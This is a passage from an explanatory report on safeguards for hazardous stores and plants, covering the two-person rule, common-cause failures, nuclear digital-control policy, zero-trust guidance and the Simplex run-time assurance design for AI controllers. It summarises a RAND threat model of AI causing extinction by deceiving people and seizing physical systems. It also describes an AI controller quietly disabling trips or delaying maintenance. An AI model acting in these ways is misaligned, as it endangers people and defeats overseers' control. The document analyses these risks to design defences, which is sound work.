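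A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) partly supported Sagan. It modelled managers who keep hiring guards until they feel secure. Infiltrators among the new guards, a form of shared failure, were the only problem that made security worse on its own. Shirking wasted money and made the infiltration worse, while overcompensation left the system with no margin. But the result on shirking, like Bunn's curves, depends on an assumption, here that each guard's effectiveness levels off rather than falling to zero. Ghaffarzadegan recommends increasing the capacity to supervise guards in step with their number, which seems sound whatever the exact curve.

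### The two-person rule under the same tests

The two-person rule holds up better against shared failures than adding guards does. An extra guard who can act alone can also betray the site alone, while a second custodian under the rule gains only the power to refuse, so adding one does not create another person who could release the weapon alone. Bunn noted that a larger guard force can make the rule possible where a small one has too few people for it, and that Russia's nuclear guards use a three-person version.

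The two-person rule still fails if one cause affects both people. Indira Gandhi's two guards conspired to kill her, and Bunn and Sagan warn that criminals can coerce employees who would pass any background check. Pairing people at random makes a conspiracy less likely, but it doesn't stop someone from coercing both people by threatening their families.

Shirking is a greater danger. Suppose one careful person misses 10% of wrong acts. If having a partner makes each person less careful, the pair still does better than one careful person as long as each misses less than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 10%. So shirking would have to triple the error rate to cancel the benefit. That margin is comfortable, but it assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, and it disappears if one of them simply watches the other's face for signs of concern. The official requirement that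 each person understand the task and be able to detect an error is the right defence, but it guarantees only that the second person could notice an error. Whether that person is paying attention is harder to certify.

Overconfidence is the hardest of the three to test because it affects decisions made far from the pair. A commander who trusts the rule may keep more weapons ready to fire, or allow them to be kept in less secure places. The total risk could then rise even if the pair did their work perfectly.

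Norman adds a fourth problem, which is that dedicated workers get around safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs. In October 1962, Air Force staff in Montana were rushing to get the first Minuteman missiles ready to defend the country. They had no guards to spare for the usual separate storage, so they put all the launch equipment and codes in one place. This bypassed the two-person rule, and for a time a single person could physically have launched a missile.

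### Smaller targets

Doubts about safeguards are a reason to consider how much material is stored. Perrow observed that a catastrophe like Bhopal needs several conditions at once: a large volume of toxic or explosive material, the wrong wind or a spark, people living nearby, and no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential but lacked some of the other conditions. Unlike the wind, the volume is something an owner can decide years in advance.

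Amory and Hunter Lovins had applied a related argument to energy in *Brittle Power* (1982), a study for the American civil-defence authorities. The United States depended on a few very large power stations, refineries and terminals, joined by long pipelines and transmission lines. The Lovinses called this system brittle because an accident or a small group of saboteurs could cut off supplies to a large region. They proposed using energy more efficiently and drawing it from many smaller sources near the users, with links that could disconnect in an emergency so that a local failure would not spread.

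Much of *Brittle Power* is about interruptions in energy supply, which call for different remedies from releases of stored energy or hazardous material. Ten small generators keep some of the lights on when one breaks down, but they alone do not make a fuel depot safer. The book's argument for dispersal also applies to stockpiles where concentration creates both dangers, such as a liquefied gas terminal. Smaller, more scattered stores of gas reduce both the loss of supply and the size of a fire.

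In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued that regulators, companies and emergency services will always fail some of the time, so a country should shrink what storms, accidents and terrorists can strike. He wanted smaller concentrations of hazardous material, fewer people in dangerous places, and less concentrated control of vital industries. A sewage works in Washington had already taken the first of these steps within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, when it replaced its railcars of chlorine gas with a form of bleach. Like Kletz's smaller stocks, this change reduced the danger without anyone having to predict what might cause a disaster.

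Explosives regulators have long set separation distances between magazines that commonly grow with the cube root of the weight of explosive, so eight times the weight needs only twice the distance. If an owner divides one store into eight equal ones, the danger zone around each has half the original radius, and the worst explosion affects a quarter as much land. But the eight zones together cover twice as much land as the original zone, so more people live with some danger.

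On 4 August 2020, a fire in a warehouse at the port of Beirut set off about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode. The explosion killed more than 200 people and damaged the homes of about 300,000. The port had kept all of the material in one building, close to crowded neighbourhoods, for about six years despite repeated warnings to officials. Had the port kept it in small, well-separated stores away from the city, the same fire would have been a much smaller disaster.

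### Few sites or many

Nuclear security officials have done the opposite for decades, gathering plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, into fewer and better guarded places. The number of countries with significant amounts of these materials fell from more than 50 in the early 1990s to 22 by the late 2010s. In the United States, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which borders suburbs, sent away the last of its most heavily guarded material in 2012.

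The reason is that a thief does not need the whole stock. In the earlier example of ten stores, each with a 1% yearly chance of failure, suppose the failure is a theft and every store holds enough for a bomb. The chance of at least one theft is again about 9.6% a year, compared with 1% for a single site. Dispersal made each loss from fire only a tenth as large, but it does not make a theft less harmful, because one bomb's worth is a catastrophe whichever store it comes from. Dispersal would help only if each site held too little for a bomb, so that a thief had to succeed more than once.

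Storing bomb material at fewer sites also lowers the cost of guarding it. Bunn explains that regulators specify the number and skill of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. A site with a little bomb material therefore needs nearly as many guards as one with a lot, and ten sites need nearly ten times as many. Consolidation also reduces the number of employees with access, which matters because, according to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

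The risk of sabotage can favour either dispersing stores or concentrating them. If attackers want to release the contents on the spot, smaller stores limit the harm, as they do in an accident. But every extra site needs protection, and attackers can choose the weakest. A country with few good guards may do better with a handful of well-defended sites, provided that none holds enough to ruin the country.

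A few strongly guarded sites are better if a small part of the stock is enough to cause a catastrophe, and many separate stores are better if it would take a large part. Owners can often get some of the benefits of both by putting well-spaced magazines inside one guarded fence, so that a thief faces the whole guard force and a fire reaches only one magazine. This also limits what a failed controller can release, provided that no single controller can open all the magazines.

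### How large is large enough to threaten humanity?

In a 2025 report, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer summarises the report in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that even an AI able to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. It considered extinction possible through engineered pathogens or large-scale production of very powerful greenhouse gases, but either would be immensely difficult, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it, and keep operating after society collapsed.

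Keeping controllers away from stockpiles addresses the second of these needs, which makes it a valuable barrier because RAND concluded that all four are necessary. Vermeer also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, which would reduce the danger whether a person or an AI was giving the orders.

But extinction is a very high threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish it from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, and note that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. An arsenal far smaller than the world's could still do enormous harm. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which hold about 3% of all warheads, could kill more than two billion people, mostly through famine. Other modellers expect much less smoke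 and therefore less cooling, so the figure is uncertain. Even so, the "minimum deterrence" force of a few hundred weapons that Schlosser proposed, and that Sagan called a valuable goal, would still be well more than enough to ruin a country.

Limits on stocks would not work well against RAND's two more plausible routes to extinction, greenhouse gases and pathogens. The greenhouse gases would have to come from new production, so a cap on what factories hold today would matter less than control over what they make. Pathogens reproduce, so a small store is hardly safer than a large one.

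## Separate safety controllers and the failures they share with the main controller

Many plants cannot shrink their stocks much further and must rely on equipment that stops a release in time. A programmable computer usually runs the process from day to day, while a second, simpler system, called a safety instrumented system, handles emergencies. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state when the main controller fails to.

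A plant should use separate computers for routine control and emergency shutdown, even though using one for both could save money. A fault in the main controller is often what starts the emergency, and a controller with the wrong level for a tank is unlikely to detect that the tank is overflowing. Engineers also keep adjusting the main controller to get more out of the plant, whereas a shutdown system should hardly ever change, so that people can test it thoroughly and rely on the result. Koelemij (2026), who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, writes in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the industry learned decades ago not to make the controller the final layer of protection.

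### A high-level trip on a storage tank

Suppose a tank is filling with petrol from a pipeline. The main controller reads the level gauge, displays the level to the operator and closes the inlet valve at the target. A high-level trip is a second chain beside this one:

1. A separate sensor sits above the normal filling level and detects liquid that should not be there. Ideally it works on a different principle from the gauge.
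2. A separate logic unit receives the signal and applies one fixed rule, which is to stop the filling if the sensor detects liquid. The main controller cannot tell it to wait.
3. A separate valve shuts off the pipeline. Designers often use a spring that closes the valve when the power fails, so a cut wire stops the delivery instead of leaving the tank unprotected.

Sharing any of these parts weakens the trip. If both chains use the same valve and it jams open, the tank will overflow even if the sensor and the logic work perfectly.

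A trip can also shut a plant down when nothing is wrong, and after several false shutdowns an operator may be tempted to switch the trip off. Many plants therefore fit three sensors and trip only when at least two detect a dangerous condition, so that one faulty sensor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown.

### What counts as an independent layer

Two international standards govern most of this equipment. IEC 61508 covers safety functions that depend on electrical or programmable devices in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers state the reliability they need as a safety integrity level (Rahimi and Rausand, 2013, *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*). At level 1, a trip that the plant rarely needs may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it should act. Each further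 level is ten times stricter, up to level 4.

To choose a level, engineers commonly estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Suppose a gauge sticks at a dangerous moment once in ten years. An alarm and the operator's response fail one time in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows once in 10,000 years:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

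The calculation is valid only if each layer is independent of the others and of the initial fault. If the alarm takes its reading from the gauge that has stuck, it adds no protection, and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. All three gauge alarms at Buncefield relied on the stuck gauge in this way. A layer must also be able to stop the accident by itself, and somebody must be able to check that it still works.

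Norway's rules for its oil and gas industry require "sufficient independence between barriers". This wording allows for some dependence, since two systems on one platform will always share something, such as the weather or the maintenance crew. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a growing tendency to fit such systems where a design is not inherently safe. For example, a company may install automatic pressure protection on a pipeline that is too weak for the highest possible pressure. This replaces a passive safeguard with an active one, which ranks lower in the order of preference that grew out of Kletz's work, and the plant depends more heavily on the trip working.

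### One contractor for both safeguards at Buncefield

The independent switch on Buncefield's Tank 912 was mechanically simple. As the petrol rose, the tank's floating lid would have lifted a hanging weight, which would have raised a magnet and set off the shutdown. The switch also had a test lever, and moving the lever to its lowest position disabled the switch. That position existed only because customers could install the same model to detect low levels, so it had no use on Tank 912. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping that far.

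The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

At that rate the gauge would have stuck about fifty times a year. If only one in fifty of those failures had risked an overflow, the switch would have had to prevent one about once a year. A switch that fails once in 100 demands would then let the tank overflow about once a century, ten times as often as in the example with the useless alarm.

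Each device's faults made the site more dependent on the other, and managers never looked at the two together. In April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until a replacement arrived in July. A busy tank nearby operated without a switch for at least nine months. The control-room screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected to the valves, and several supervisors did not know this. The courts later ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

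At Buncefield, one contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from a coupling factor, which is something several devices share that exposes them to the same cause. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, location, procedures and maintenance staff. The gauge and the switch had different immediate faults, so they may not count as a common-cause failure under a strict definition. But they shared a contractor and management, which a wiring diagram would not show.

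### The beta factor

Engineers usually include shared failures in their calculations by using the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model divides each device's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all the similar devices at once. Beta (β) is the fraction of a device's failures that are shared.

Take two channels, each with its own sensor and logic, where either one can stop the filling. Each fails once in 100 demands. If they are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures are shared:

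- The chance of a shared failure is 5% of 1/100, or 5 in 10,000.
- The chance that both fail separately is 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.9 in 10,000.

The two channels fail together about six times in 10,000, so the small fraction of failures they share accounts for most of the risk. Adding a third channel hardly reduces that risk.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both of two channels fail, per 10,000 demands | All three of three channels fail, per 10,000 demands |
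|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 12% | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 20.6 | 20.0 |

With no shared failures, the third channel makes the system 100 times less likely to fail. If 5% of failures are shared (β = 5%), it removes only about a seventh of the risk, and the money would be better spent on reducing β. The model somewhat understates the third channel's benefit in this case, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. A badly trained technician, for example, might miscalibrate only two sensors out of three.

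β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, training and equipment variety. The answers give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that the standard does not explain the scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses may not change the result. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, many plants use values of 1% to 5%.

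Those figures look optimistic. Hauge and colleagues went through some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the staff. They recommended much higher values than the industry's own data handbook:

| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | β suggested after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure, level and other process sensors | 6% | 15% |
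| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |

In the two-channel example, going from 5% to 12% doubles the chance that both channels fail. However, the installations varied widely. Some had no shared failures in certain types of equipment, while others had far too many, so even a better average is a poor guide to a particular site. A plant can learn more from its own maintenance records if its staff record the faults.

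### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Duplicate pumps and valves mostly wear out at different times, but software does not wear out. Two safety computers running the same program share its mistakes from the first day, so the same unusual input can make both fail at once. In 1978 computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the program from the same specification and the computers vote on the answer. This method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

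Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted 28th version.

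Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on only 7 cases in 10,000. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others. The same faults also appeared at both universities, so common teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected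 that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that many people get them wrong for that reason.

Voting among three of the programs still cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 0.4 in 10,000, about an eighteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to roughly one in a million, an improvement of several hundred times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

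Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the technique's leading advocate, and some of his former students criticized the experiment. They said its student programmers had followed a casual process and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. In their own later six-version experiment, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics should have counted how often programs failed on the same input, which can happen even when the programs have different faults. They could find no evidence that the UCLA group had checked this. The programs in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates had been much less reliable than Knight and Leveson's. They also argued that the UCLA specification had prescribed the methods in so much detail that the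 six versions were nearly the same design.

Most of this reply is convincing, and other evidence supports it. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA team led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and found that they did not fail independently either. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their own result applied to one small program, and neither study shows how often professional teams would make the same mistakes in a large one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the very low failure rates that aircraft need. Weapon designers had the same problem with their two stronglinks.

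A plant with a safe state can run two versions of a program and simply switch to that state when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and any disagreement turns the lights red. A tank could similarly close its inlet whenever two programs disagree. This would catch every mistake except those in which both programs give the same wrong answer.

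Cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming for decades. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, reports that people are trying it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply. They should be cautious, because the 27 people at two universities in the older study made overlapping mistakes, and the mistakes in 27 programs from one model will probably overlap more.

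A second system usually works better if it measures something different from the first. At Buncefield, comparing the level reading with the volume of petrol arriving through the pipeline could have revealed that the reading had stopped changing. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two did not match, but the site had not upgraded.

### Diverse backups in nuclear plants

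American nuclear regulators have worried about shared failures since before reactors had digital controls. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated civilian reactors, asked manufacturers to look for faults that could disable several safety systems at once. The commission's 1971 design criteria limit the connections between a reactor's control system and the protection system that shuts it down. They also require two independent means of controlling the chain reaction that work on different principles.

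Computers made the problem harder. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that most digital systems are too complex to test completely. Identical copies of a program can therefore carry the same hidden defect until a rare plant condition triggers it in all of them. The defect may stop the protection from acting, or make it act when it should not. A digital upgrade may also link functions that used to run on separate equipment.

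Under a 1993 policy, the NRC requires applicants to assume that the digital system has failed in this way, regardless of how likely that is, and to show that the plant would still cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If the protection computers might fail to respond to a loss of cooling, for instance, the plant needs another way to respond that is unlikely to have the same defect.

In August 2022, Daniel Dorman, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to relax the policy on these failures in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. He wanted to let applicants use the level of risk to justify their designs, even if some plants would then have no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with changes. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires a diverse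 backup if the shared failure would add significantly to the risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. The backup can perform a different function, and a person can operate it if there is enough time.

The new policy has some merit, since every extra system needs maintenance and can cause false shutdowns. It works well when an applicant shows that the plant could tolerate the failure, but less well when the applicant argues that the failure is very unlikely, because the NRC acknowledges in its own guidance that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are.

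The policy also requires displays and manual controls in the main control room that are unlikely to fail along with the digital system, although an applicant may propose an equally safe alternative. The supervisor at Buncefield had no independent display, and could shut down two of the three pipelines in an emergency only by telephoning another terminal, setting off a high-level switch or using an alarm point on the neighbouring site.

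### Intruders and the zero-trust guidance of 2026

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant with malware called Trisis. The attack undermined the assumption that separating a safety system from the main controller would keep it out of an intruder's reach. Engineers had designed the separation mainly to protect against accidents, and the beta factor also assumes that failures are accidental. An intruder who can reach both systems can deliberately make them fail together, even if joint failures are rare in the maintenance records. Separate sensors, logic and valves are therefore not enough if the two systems share a network or a set of passwords.

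*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA and four other parts of the US government published on 29 April 2026, gives current American advice on this. Under "zero trust", defenders check each request for access, even from a person or device already inside the network, and plan as if an intruder has already got in.

The guidance recommends keeping safety systems in a separate network zone from the control systems. It warns that this may not be enough, because people can connect networks that were meant to be separate or set up a boundary incorrectly. It also advises against connecting the plant's login system to the office's. Changing the logic of a critical system should require two forms of authentication, one of which is often physical presence at the equipment.

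CISA suggests that shutting a plant down when defenders find an intruder on its safety network can limit the harm to lost money. This is good advice for a tank that is safe when nothing flows. But the defenders have to detect the intruder first, and CISA acknowledges that much industrial equipment keeps few records of its activity. Many older devices also cannot check a user's identity, so the plant has to put identity checks in the systems around them.

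The "always/never" conflict from nuclear weapons also arises here. A check that keeps out an intruder can also keep out an operator who urgently needs to close a valve. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends special accounts for it that are short-lived and strictly audited.

Identity checks do little about an AI controller that has permission to be there and pursues the wrong goal. For that, the plant has to limit what the controller is allowed to do. Koelemij would let AI systems advise, optimise and coordinate, but would not let them alter shutdown logic, change the level at which a trip acts, or suppress or bypass a safety function. This is one practitioner's opinion, but a trip that the controller can switch off is no protection against the controller. (Run-time assurance applies a similar idea to the controller's ordinary commands, with a simple program that can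 take over from a complex one.)

Koelemij also lists less direct ways for an AI system to reduce a plant's safety margin, such as delaying maintenance or changing the priority of alarms. At Buncefield, poor maintenance and testing were enough to disable the independent switch. An AI system that schedules tests or decides which faults to repair could weaken a trip in the same way without having access to it.

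## Learning systems that run plants within fixed limits, since 2018

Koelemij would let AI optimise a plant's process but give it no power over the shutdown system. Companies have run some equipment on roughly those terms since 2018. The AI sets valves or cooling equipment directly, without a person approving each command, but conventional automation restricts what it can do and can take over from it.

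### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out by hand. They learned some better practices, such as spreading the load over more machines, but the work took too much effort, and they asked whether the system could save as much energy without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly.

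Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination that uses the least energy within the operators' safety constraints. It sends the instructions from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

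The AI could adjust the cooling only within a deliberately narrow range, which gave up some of the possible savings. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It could not change the local limits, and an operator could switch it off at any moment and return to the ordinary rules. By Google's own measurements, the energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its earlier level when direct control began, and about 30% below that level nine months later.

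A data centre is a fairly forgiving place to try this, because a failed cooling controller would mostly damage servers and interrupt services.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

A chemical plant at Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, a flammable gas used in synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves keep the liquid in the column at the right level while making the most of waste heat from elsewhere. Rain or a sudden change in temperature upsets this balance. Conventional automation could not correct for these disturbances, so operators had to set the valves by hand.

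The automation company Yokogawa built a controller for this job using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. It learned in a simulator. Engineers then compared its choices with past and live data from the plant, and for a time operators entered the settings it chose themselves. As Yokogawa (2022) reported, the program then ran the valves on its own for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The project took 18 months, from simulator to direct control.

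The AI controlled only the two valves. The plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and staff could stop the AI and return to normal control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators worried about a controller should not feel they need permission to switch it off.

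The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023 after nearly a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system used 40% less steam than operators had used to maintain the level by hand. The two companies measured this saving themselves.

A 35-day trial could not establish the 100% reliability that plant staff later attributed to the AI. If failures come at a steady rate, 35 days without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that they happen no more often than about once every 12 days. A year without one would show only that they happen no more than about three times a year. That much evidence may be enough for a controller backed by a separate shutdown system, but it would be far too little for a plant's last barrier.

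### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several controllers of the same type were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses chemicals called amines to remove carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa calls the controllers "agents", but they are narrow programs trained for one process, unlike AI agents that plan their own work and use software tools.

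Engineers introduced the system at Fadhili in three phases and connected it to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. The companies were still evaluating the system.

Honeywell ran a live trial of AI agents at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi (Honeywell, 2026). The agents recommend actions and make some decisions automatically when conditions become abnormal. In several pilots, Honeywell's platform predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average. The company's announcement did not specify which equipment the agents could operate or within what limits. These details matter because abnormal conditions are rare, so a learning system usually has little data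 about them.

Honeywell also promotes the platform as a way for each operator to cover more of the plant, and for less experienced people to run it as experienced operators retire. This may work well while the AI is running, but if the AI fails, these operators will have to take over a larger area with less practice.

Some companies use learning systems only to advise operators. In November 2026 Evonik described a system at its Oxeno sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, that suggests efficient settings for separating chemicals. The company trained it on more than a million simulated operating conditions, and operators make the final decision. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. Comparing this with Yokogawa's 40% does not show that direct control saves more than advice, because Yokogawa's figure covered a single task at a different plant, where the system replaced manual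 control.

### The Simplex architecture

Standards for critical equipment can require failure rates below one in a billion. On a well-known image recognition test, a 5% error rate counts as excellent, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The National Academies committee rightly concludes that statistical learning alone will not close a gap of that size, though the comparison is loose because mislabelling a photograph is very different from losing control of a valve. The committee also points out that a learned model is unreliable in conditions outside its training data and often cannot detect such conditions.

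Well before modern AI, engineers had a partial answer to this problem in run-time assurance, which places a simple, checked controller beside a complex one, ready to take over before the plant crosses a safety limit. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) so that factories could upgrade their software safely.

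At the time, a critical plant typically ran the same program on several computers and took a majority vote. Sha and his colleagues noticed that this made upgrades nearly impossible. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the old ones outvoted the new ones and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded a majority, the new program would win the vote even when it had a bug. Simplex avoids this problem by giving the old and new programs different roles.

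*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, sets out the parts:

- A complex controller, which nobody has been able to verify, runs the plant in normal conditions. It could be an AI system.
- A simple safety controller is always ready with a safe command.
- A monitor watches for an approaching breach of a safety limit.
- A switch passes control from the complex controller to the simple one when the monitor detects a problem.

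The monitor only needs to check whether the simple controller could still recover the situation after a command. It rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest, without judging whether they are good commands. Sha explains why in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using a comparison with a program that sorts a list. A checker can easily confirm that a list is in order, but often nobody can tell whether a command to a physical system is correct.

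Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and was new when the aircraft was designed. Its second controller uses methods from the older 747 that pilots and engineers had relied on for over 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old methods can handle. The untrusted part can also be a person, such as a hospital patient who presses a button to get morphine from a pump. The system has to be safe whatever the patient does with the button.

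Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the result as a combination of two algorithms with the safety of one and the features of the other. The owner of a stockpile could therefore use an AI controller without first proving that it always behaves well.

### How early the switch must act

A filling tank shows how the switching rule works. Suppose an AI system decides how far to open the inlet valve, and the simple controller can do only one thing, which is to close it. The figures are invented:

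- The tank overflows at 10 metres and has a floor area of 500 square metres.
- At full flow the level rises 5 centimetres a minute.
- The monitor checks the level once a minute.
- The valve takes four minutes to close, and the flow falls steadily to zero during that time.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the general rule. The monitor predicts what state the plant would be in at the next check if it followed the AI's command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor lets the command through, and otherwise the plant receives the backup command.

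The difficulty is deciding which states are safe. A level below the rim can still be unsafe, because the valve takes four minutes to close and in that time lets in as much petrol as two minutes of full flow, enough to raise the level by 10 centimetres. Suppose the monitor treats any level below the rim as safe, and the level is 9.94 metres. Another minute at full flow would bring it to 9.99, so the monitor lets the AI continue. At the next check the prediction is 10.04, and the simple controller starts to close the valve. The level would still reach 10.09 metres, and about 45 cubic metres would spill even though every part had worked as designed.

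A level is therefore safe only if the simple controller can still prevent an overflow from there. If the sensor can also be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the margin has to cover:

- 5 cm for the minute until the next check;
- 10 cm for the time the valve takes to close;
- 10 cm for the sensor's error.

The monitor must take control of the valve from the AI at the first check that shows a level above 9.75 metres, which leaves a safety margin of 25 centimetres before an overflow. In the terms Sha and colleagues used in 1995, levels up to 9.75 metres are operational states, levels between 9.75 metres and an overflow are hazardous states, and an overflow is a mishap state.

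The margin grows quickly if conditions are worse:

| Change to the example | Margin needed | AI loses control above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 cm | 9.75 m |
| The valve takes eight minutes to close | 35 cm | 9.65 m |
| The monitor checks every five minutes | 45 cm | 9.55 m |
| The petrol arrives three times as fast | 55 cm | 9.45 m |
| The sensor can read 1.2 m too low, as at Taum Sauk | 135 cm | 8.65 m |

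A fixed limit of 9.75 metres is stricter than necessary when the AI is filling the tank slowly. At half the flow, a margin of 17.5 centimetres would be enough. A monitor that recalculated the margin for each command would let the AI use more of the tank, but it would need more code, which someone would have to check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) is one of many attempts to find switching rules that are safe without being too cautious. For a tank, the fixed limit seems better, because recalculating the margin would gain less than 1% of the capacity.

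The plant also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regained control of the valve as soon as the level fell below 9.75 metres, the valve might open and close repeatedly. Waiting until the level fell below a lower threshold, such as 9.5 metres, would prevent this.

The tank should still have a separate high-level trip in case the monitor fails. The owner would then measure the 25 centimetres down from the trip's level, so that the trip operates only if the monitor has failed.

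### What the monitor depends on

The limit of 9.75 metres is correct only if the tank never fills faster than 5 centimetres a minute. If someone connects a second pipeline without updating the calculation, the monitor will act too late, even if its software implements the old calculation correctly.

Sha and colleagues also assumed that the controllers can observe the plant's state. A monitor that relied on Buncefield's stuck gauge would have approved every command until the tank overflowed, so a monitor, like a trip, needs its own measurement.

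The plant must also have a safe state to fall back to. A petrol tank has one as long as the pipeline's operator can stop the delivery, but stopping does not make many other processes safe. The chemical in the Bhopal tank, for example, needed constant cooling. In such cases the simple controller has to be good enough to keep the process running, just as the 747 methods on the Boeing 777 can keep the aircraft flying.

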